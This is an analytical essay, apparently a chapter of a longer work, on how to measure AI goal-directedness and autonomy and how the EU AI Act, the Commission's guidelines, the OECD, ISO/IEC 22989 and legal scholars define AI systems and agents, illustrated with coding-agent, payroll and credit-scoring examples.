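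The line between Class II and Class III is a bigger problem, because it depends on what the observer counts as memory. Leaving out the noise, one can treat the changing rule Tₜ as part of the system's internal state and write a single fixed rule, F, for the whole process:

(Rₜ, Tₜ₊₁) = F(Tₜ, Iₜ)

F maps the current state and input to the output and next state. Because F never changes, the Class III system now looks like a Class II system with more memory. Kagan and colleagues call the ordinary memristor's rule fixed because the equation for its resistance stays the same, even though the resistance itself changes. But the adaptive memristor's equations also stay the same. One could distinguish adaptation from ordinary memory by its slower speed, which would require someone to decide how slow it must be.

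The class also depends on the system's boundary, which Kagan and colleagues admit can be fuzzy. A system belongs to the highest class found inside it, and they put biological neural networks in Class III, so a deployment that includes its user is in Class III. The coding agent without its user is harder to place. It is in Class II if the harness's record of the conversation is memory, but in Class III if what it learns from the conversation changes its rule. Measuring how a system's responses change over time is useful and requires less guesswork about goals than most of the other tests, but it still requires a frame.

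### Measuring within a stated frame

A quantity can depend on a frame of reference and still be measurable. If someone walks forwards at 1 metre per second on a train travelling at 30 metres per second, their velocity is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground, and both figures are correct. In the same way, a coding agent's goal-directedness could be a fact about that agent, given a particular boundary, goal and set of tasks. This answers much of Kagan and colleagues' objection.

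The velocity analogy is less helpful for comparing systems. Anyone who knows the train's velocity can convert the walker's velocity from one frame to the other, but there is no general formula for converting a goal-directedness score from one boundary to another. Two objects can also share a frame in physics, while an agent's boundary has to go around a particular system. A coding agent and a thermostat have no parts in common, so "the same boundary" can only mean boundaries drawn by the same rule, such as including everything in the product and excluding its user.

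Even the ranking of two coding agents can depend on how an evaluator tests them. Suppose agent A fixes 60% of a set of bugs and agent B fixes 50% when the evaluator runs both models in the same simple harness. With their own harnesses, A fixes 62% and B fixes 70%, because B's harness makes it check its work. The first test compares the models and the second compares the products. Both results are correct, but calling one agent "better at pursuing goals" would leave out which comparison the evaluator made.

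For two results to be comparable, each evaluator would have to report at least the following:

| Choice | What to report for a coding agent |
| --- | --- |
| Boundary | The versions of the model and harness, the tools and saved notes, and whether the user and any classifier are inside, outside or absent |
| Source of actions | Which conditions the evaluator changed, whether the agent could find out beforehand, and whether retraining counts |
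| Goal | The goal tested, the alternatives considered, and the random or ideal behaviour used for comparison |
| Adaptation | Which changes in behaviour count, and how long the agent had to make them |

They would also have to use the same tasks or show that the difference doesn't matter. The report should include success rates and the number of interventions too, because readers can compare these without agreeing on what counts as the agent, as long as the tests included the same parts.

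An evaluator can also repeat a comparison in several frames. If one agent scores higher with every boundary and goal that a reader might reasonably choose, the reader can accept the ranking without choosing a frame. If the ranking changes, as it does for A and B, the evaluator should publish both results, because a developer choosing a model needs the first and a company buying a finished product needs the second.

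## How laws and standards use autonomy to define AI

A regulator has to decide whether a rule applies to a particular program. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, includes autonomy in its definition of an "AI system". Apart from a separate chapter on general-purpose models, the Act applies only to software that meets this definition.

### The European Union's minimum

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) split the definition, in Article 3(1) of the Act, into seven elements. An AI system:

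1. runs on a machine
2. is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy"
3. may adapt after deployment
4. has explicit or implicit objectives
5. infers from its input how to generate outputs
6. produces outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions
7. can influence a physical or virtual environment through those outputs

The European Commission produced a first version of the guidelines in February 2025 and the final text in July. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

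The definition refers to "varying levels" of autonomy but doesn't include a scale. According to the official explanation on the European Commission's *Recital 12* page, AI systems have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some ability to operate without human intervention. Of the four senses of autonomy, this is independence from the operator.

The guidelines set a very low minimum for autonomy, ruling out only systems that work entirely under manual control. A system can meet this minimum even if a person types in all its input, as long as nobody controls or exactly specifies the output. Russell and Norvig's pocket calculator meets it, because the user presses the keys but the calculator works out the answer. A crane that moves only when its driver moves a lever would presumably fail.

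The guidelines are slightly inconsistent about how much independence a system needs. The recital uses the phrase "some degree", while one paragraph of the guidelines uses "some reasonable degree" without explaining what counts as reasonable. The same paragraph calls the level of autonomy a necessary condition, although the definition requires only that a system have some autonomy, at any level.

### What the inference element excludes

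Nearly all software has this much autonomy, so autonomy can't distinguish AI systems from ordinary programs. The European Commission instead uses the fifth element, inference, which it calls a "key, indispensable condition". According to the recital, the definition should not cover systems that automatically carry out rules written solely by people.

Engineers often use "inference" to mean running a finished model on new input. The guidelines use the word more broadly, to include how developers built the system. Developers can use either machine learning, as when a spam filter learns from emails that people have labelled, or a logic- or knowledge-based method, as when an expert system draws conclusions about a patient from medical knowledge that specialists have encoded.

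The guidelines then give four kinds of software that fall outside the definition:

- basic data processing, such as sorting a customer database or showing total sales on a dashboard
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that looks ahead using the minimax algorithm, which assumes that each player will choose their own best move
- simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's
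- some optimisation software, such as a learned shortcut that speeds up the treatment of clouds in a weather model

All of these can run without human intervention once someone has started them, so the autonomy element excludes none of them.

The chess example is hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines, which include "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that enable inference, because minimax is a search method. The OECD's *What is AI?* gives IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as an example of symbolic AI and credits its good moves largely to its ability to reason about how a game might continue. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, used a form of minimax, so the Commission's example seems to exclude it from the definition of AI.

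The guidelines are also unclear about logistic regression, a statistical method that can estimate from past loans how likely a new borrower is to repay. They mention it among the traditional methods that do only "basic data processing". Yet a model fitted to past loans, each labelled as repaid or not, also matches their description of supervised learning, which counts as an AI technique. The passage may exclude only software that speeds up such methods. The Commission adds that many years of established use can indicate that a system does only basic data processing, so a technique's age can affect whether it counts as AI.

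For a bank, the answer matters, because assessing people's creditworthiness is one of the Act's high-risk uses.

### The payroll program and the coding agent

The payroll program meets the autonomy element, since it calculates everyone's pay from the hours someone enters. It fails the inference element because it only follows rules that people wrote, so it is not an AI system.

If the company added a component trained on past cases to flag suspicious overtime claims, that component would count as AI, because the guidelines list fraud detection trained on labelled transactions as an example. The program would still need as much human help as before.

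A payroll program with several hundred tax rules is harder to classify. If it chains these rules together to work out which allowances an employee can claim, it resembles an expert system, which also reasons from rules that people wrote. The guidelines count early medical expert systems as AI but later refer to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference.

The coding agent is much easier to classify. The guidelines give language models as an example of self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data. The agent's edits also clearly affect a virtual environment. Its frozen weights don't disqualify it, because a system "may" adapt after deployment but doesn't have to. The agent qualifies in both Manual and Auto mode, since a user who approves an edit hasn't specified what the edit should contain.

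The guidelines call an agent's proposal a recommendation if a person evaluates it and a decision if it takes effect automatically. Turning off approval prompts therefore changes many of the agent's outputs from recommendations to decisions. However, the categories don't form a consistent scale of human involvement, because the guidelines say that predictions require the least human involvement but describe decisions as involving no human intervention.

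The table's verdicts on the chess program and the medical expert system come from examples in the guidelines. The other verdicts come from applying the guidelines' wording.

| System | Some independence | Inference | AI system under the Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pocket calculator | Yes | No | No |
| Payroll program | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat with a fixed rule | Yes | No | No |
| Chess program using minimax | Yes | Too limited | No |
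| Early medical expert system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invoice workflow with a language model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coding agent in either mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every row has the same entry in the independence column. The workflow and the coding agent also get the same result, so Anthropic's distinction between them does not affect whether the Act applies.

The inference element is closer to independence from the designer, since it depends on whether people wrote all of a system's rules. A language model is easier to classify under the guidelines than under Russell and Norvig's account. Learning from data during development is enough to meet the inference element, so it doesn't matter whether pretraining counts as experience or as built-in knowledge. But inference isn't the same as independence from the designer, since an expert system can meet the inference element without learning anything.

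### The OECD's continuum

The EU took much of its wording from the OECD, whose member countries revised their definition in November 2023. The earlier version described AI systems as designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. The revised version covers autonomy in a separate sentence: "Different AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment."

The OECD explained that readers might have taken the old wording to mean that a single system's autonomy could change over time, which the OECD hadn't intended. The AI Act kept the old wording. The unintended reading describes a coding agent fairly well, because its user can change how independently it works in the middle of a task.

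The revision also makes autonomy less important to the definition. Under the Act, a system must have some autonomy to qualify. The OECD defines an AI system in its first sentence and mentions autonomy only in the second, which describes how such systems differ. Read this way, the OECD definition sets no minimum level of autonomy, though the practical difference is small because even a calculator meets the EU's minimum.

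The OECD's (2024) memorandum explaining the revised wording defines autonomy as "the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement" after people have delegated autonomy to it and automated a process. *What is AI?* repeats this definition. The definition explicitly treats autonomy as a matter of degree but gives no unit or levels. It also combines learning and acting without explaining how to rate a system that is high on one and low on the other.

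The OECD is more cautious about goals. It says a system's objectives always trace back to whoever began its development, although some systems develop their own objectives along the way or set objectives for other systems. For example, an orchestrator that divides a programming job among several models sets objectives for those models. By the OECD's account, it has some freedom over subgoals, but the original objective still comes from people.

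The payroll program is harder to exclude under the OECD's definition than under the EU's. The OECD says a system infers how to generate outputs when it processes input through one or more models and algorithms, and it counts rules written by people as one source of a system's objectives. Its example is a driving system with the rule "If the traffic light is red, stop." A payroll rule that pays extra for more than 40 hours of work has the same form. The OECD's text lacks the EU recital's exclusion for rules written only by people, and the OECD says there is "no clear red line" between AI and other software.

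### Automation and autonomy in the international standard

The main international vocabulary for AI, known as ISO/IEC 22989, uses "autonomy" for something much rarer. In ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the standards bodies ISO and IEC define three related terms:

- automation: working without human intervention under specified conditions
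- heteronomy: operating under the constraint of outside intervention, control or oversight
- autonomy: being "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight

A note to the standard's definition of an AI system says that AI systems operate with "varying levels of automation". The Act uses almost the same phrase, but with "autonomy" instead of "automation". A system with a low level of autonomy under the Act would be described as automated under the standard.

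The standard therefore reserves "autonomy" for something close to independence in goals. Like SAE International, which advises against calling self-driving cars autonomous, it treats ordinary unattended operation as a different property. Under its definition, a system is either autonomous or not. According to an AI Standards Hub description of work on controllability, which cites a draft of the standard, heteronomous systems range from direct external control to no external control. That is a scale, but the end with no control is puzzling because a system under no external control doesn't fit the standard's own definition of heteronomy.

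The thermostat is automated but not autonomous, since it can't give itself a new purpose. The coding agent is probably not autonomous either, since it ordinarily takes its goal from the user. The word "capable" leaves some doubt, because an agent that can run any command might be able to edit the file containing its standing instructions. If that ability is enough, the agent could count as autonomous even though its user has forbidden it to touch the file. If the agent must also be free of oversight, it doesn't count as long as someone can stop it.

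The European standards bodies adopted the text unchanged in June 2023, in the edition listed as ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). So an official European standard and a European law now use "autonomy" differently. The Commission's guidelines cite the standard when they explain inference, to show that the standard and the Act agree, but not when they explain autonomy. If a court read "autonomy" in Article 3(1) as the standard defines it, the Act would apply to very few systems, and probably not to the coding agent.

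The standards bodies are still revising the vocabulary. A draft *Amendment 1* (2025) adds terms for generative AI, and *Amendment 2* became a registered project in October 2025.

### Definitions of an AI agent

The standard also defines an "AI agent" as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals. This adds automation and goals to Russell and Norvig's definition. It does not require autonomy in the standard's strict sense, so an AI agent may operate under constant oversight. A thermostat seems to qualify if keeping a room at 20°C counts as its goal. The definition also does not require a language model, planning or several steps, and it does not grade agents on a scale.

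The Commission's guidelines don't treat agents as a separate category. They use the word "agents" only for what a self-driving car encounters on the road. A coding agent and a spam filter both fall under the Act's definition because their developers built them with an AI technique.

Legal scholars have described AI agents in terms closer to those used by the companies that sell them. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) compares language models that produce content on request to "copilots", and agents that can independently pursue complex goals to "autopilots". He describes agents as planning and using tools with only limited human oversight, which is again independence from the operator, but he doesn't say how limited the oversight must be.

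In American common law, an agent is someone who acts for another. Kolt explains that the agent must also be under the other person's control, and that both must agree to the arrangement. A system under no human control would be the most autonomous kind of AI agent, but it would not meet the legal requirement of control. Kolt uses agency law to analyse problems with AI agents, and this analysis doesn't require showing that the software can consent.

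His example is a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user may not have said whether the agent can use any website, when it has to ask permission, or whether it can hand work to other agents. These questions concern permitted autonomy. Neither the EU's definition nor the standard's helps answer them, because the agent meets both definitions whatever the user has allowed.

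The table compares the definitions.

| Source | Sense of the term | Threshold or scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, "autonomy" | Independence from the operator | A very low threshold |
| OECD, "autonomy" | Learning or acting without people | Degrees, but no levels and no minimum |
| ISO/IEC, "automation" | Independence from the operator under specified conditions | Levels, which the definition doesn't specify |
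| ISO/IEC, "autonomy" | Mainly independence in goals | A high threshold |
| ISO/IEC, "AI agent" | Automation combined with sensing, acting and goals | A low threshold |
| Kolt, "AI agent" | Independence from the operator | Neither |

### Which duties apply

The Act's rules for AI systems apply only to programs that meet its definition, and the European Commission says the vast majority of AI systems have no regulatory requirements under the Act. The main duties concern prohibited practices, high-risk systems and a few cases in which people must be told about the use of AI. These duties depend mostly on what a system is for, so a coding agent that fixes tests doesn't become high-risk just because its user chooses Auto mode.

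Autonomy can still matter to a provider after its system has met the definition of AI. The guidelines call the level of autonomy "an important consideration" in designing human oversight and other safeguards, but they give no method for measuring it. A provider therefore has to judge whether an agent that deletes files without asking needs stronger safeguards than one that asks first.

### Broad wording or a sharper line

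Broad wording prevents a developer from escaping the law with a small change to the product. If the Act applied only to systems that act without approval, a coding agent would move in and out of its scope each time the user turned approval on or off. A company could also avoid the Act by adding an approval button that customers press without reading what they are approving.

The OECD words its definition broadly because ideas of what counts as AI keep changing. Many people no longer think of software that reads printed text as AI, though it uses textbook AI methods. The OECD expects lawmakers to add narrower criteria for particular uses, as the Act does with its high-risk categories. The OECD also points out that simple systems can be risky, so requiring more sophistication or independence would not necessarily pick out the dangerous systems.

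The EU AI Act's definition leaves it unclear whether some systems count as AI. Recital 12 lists legal certainty as one of the definition's aims, but the European Commission's guidelines say that neither an automatic test nor a complete list of AI systems is possible. In Conventus Law's *EU*, lawyers at Linklaters complain that the guidelines leave "plenty of grey" and raise more questions than they answer. They add that this may not matter much, because the technology needed for the most heavily regulated uses will often clearly be AI.

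Credit scoring is an awkward exception because a bank can do it with a decades-old method. Suppose one bank rejects applicants using a formula that its staff wrote, and another uses an identical formula that a computer learned from past loans. Both banks would reject the same people, but the Act does not cover the first formula and may cover the second, depending on how a court reads the passage about logistic regression. The two programs have the same agent function, in Russell and Norvig's terms, so any legal difference between them depends on how they were made.

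How a formula was made can matter, because the staff who wrote the first one can presumably explain each part of it, whereas a learned model may use patterns that nobody at the bank has noticed. This is a strong argument for regulating large neural networks, but a weak one for regulating a learned formula with five numbers, which anyone can read.

For agents, a clearer cutoff would probably be more useful in specific legal duties than in the definition of AI. A rule could require a stop button and a record of actions for any system that can make irreversible changes without approval. It would apply to a coding agent with permission to delete a customer database, but not to one that can only propose the command. An inspector could check the agent's permissions without deciding how autonomous it was overall. Unless lawmakers limited the rule to AI systems, it would also cover a payroll program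 that can send wages without approval.
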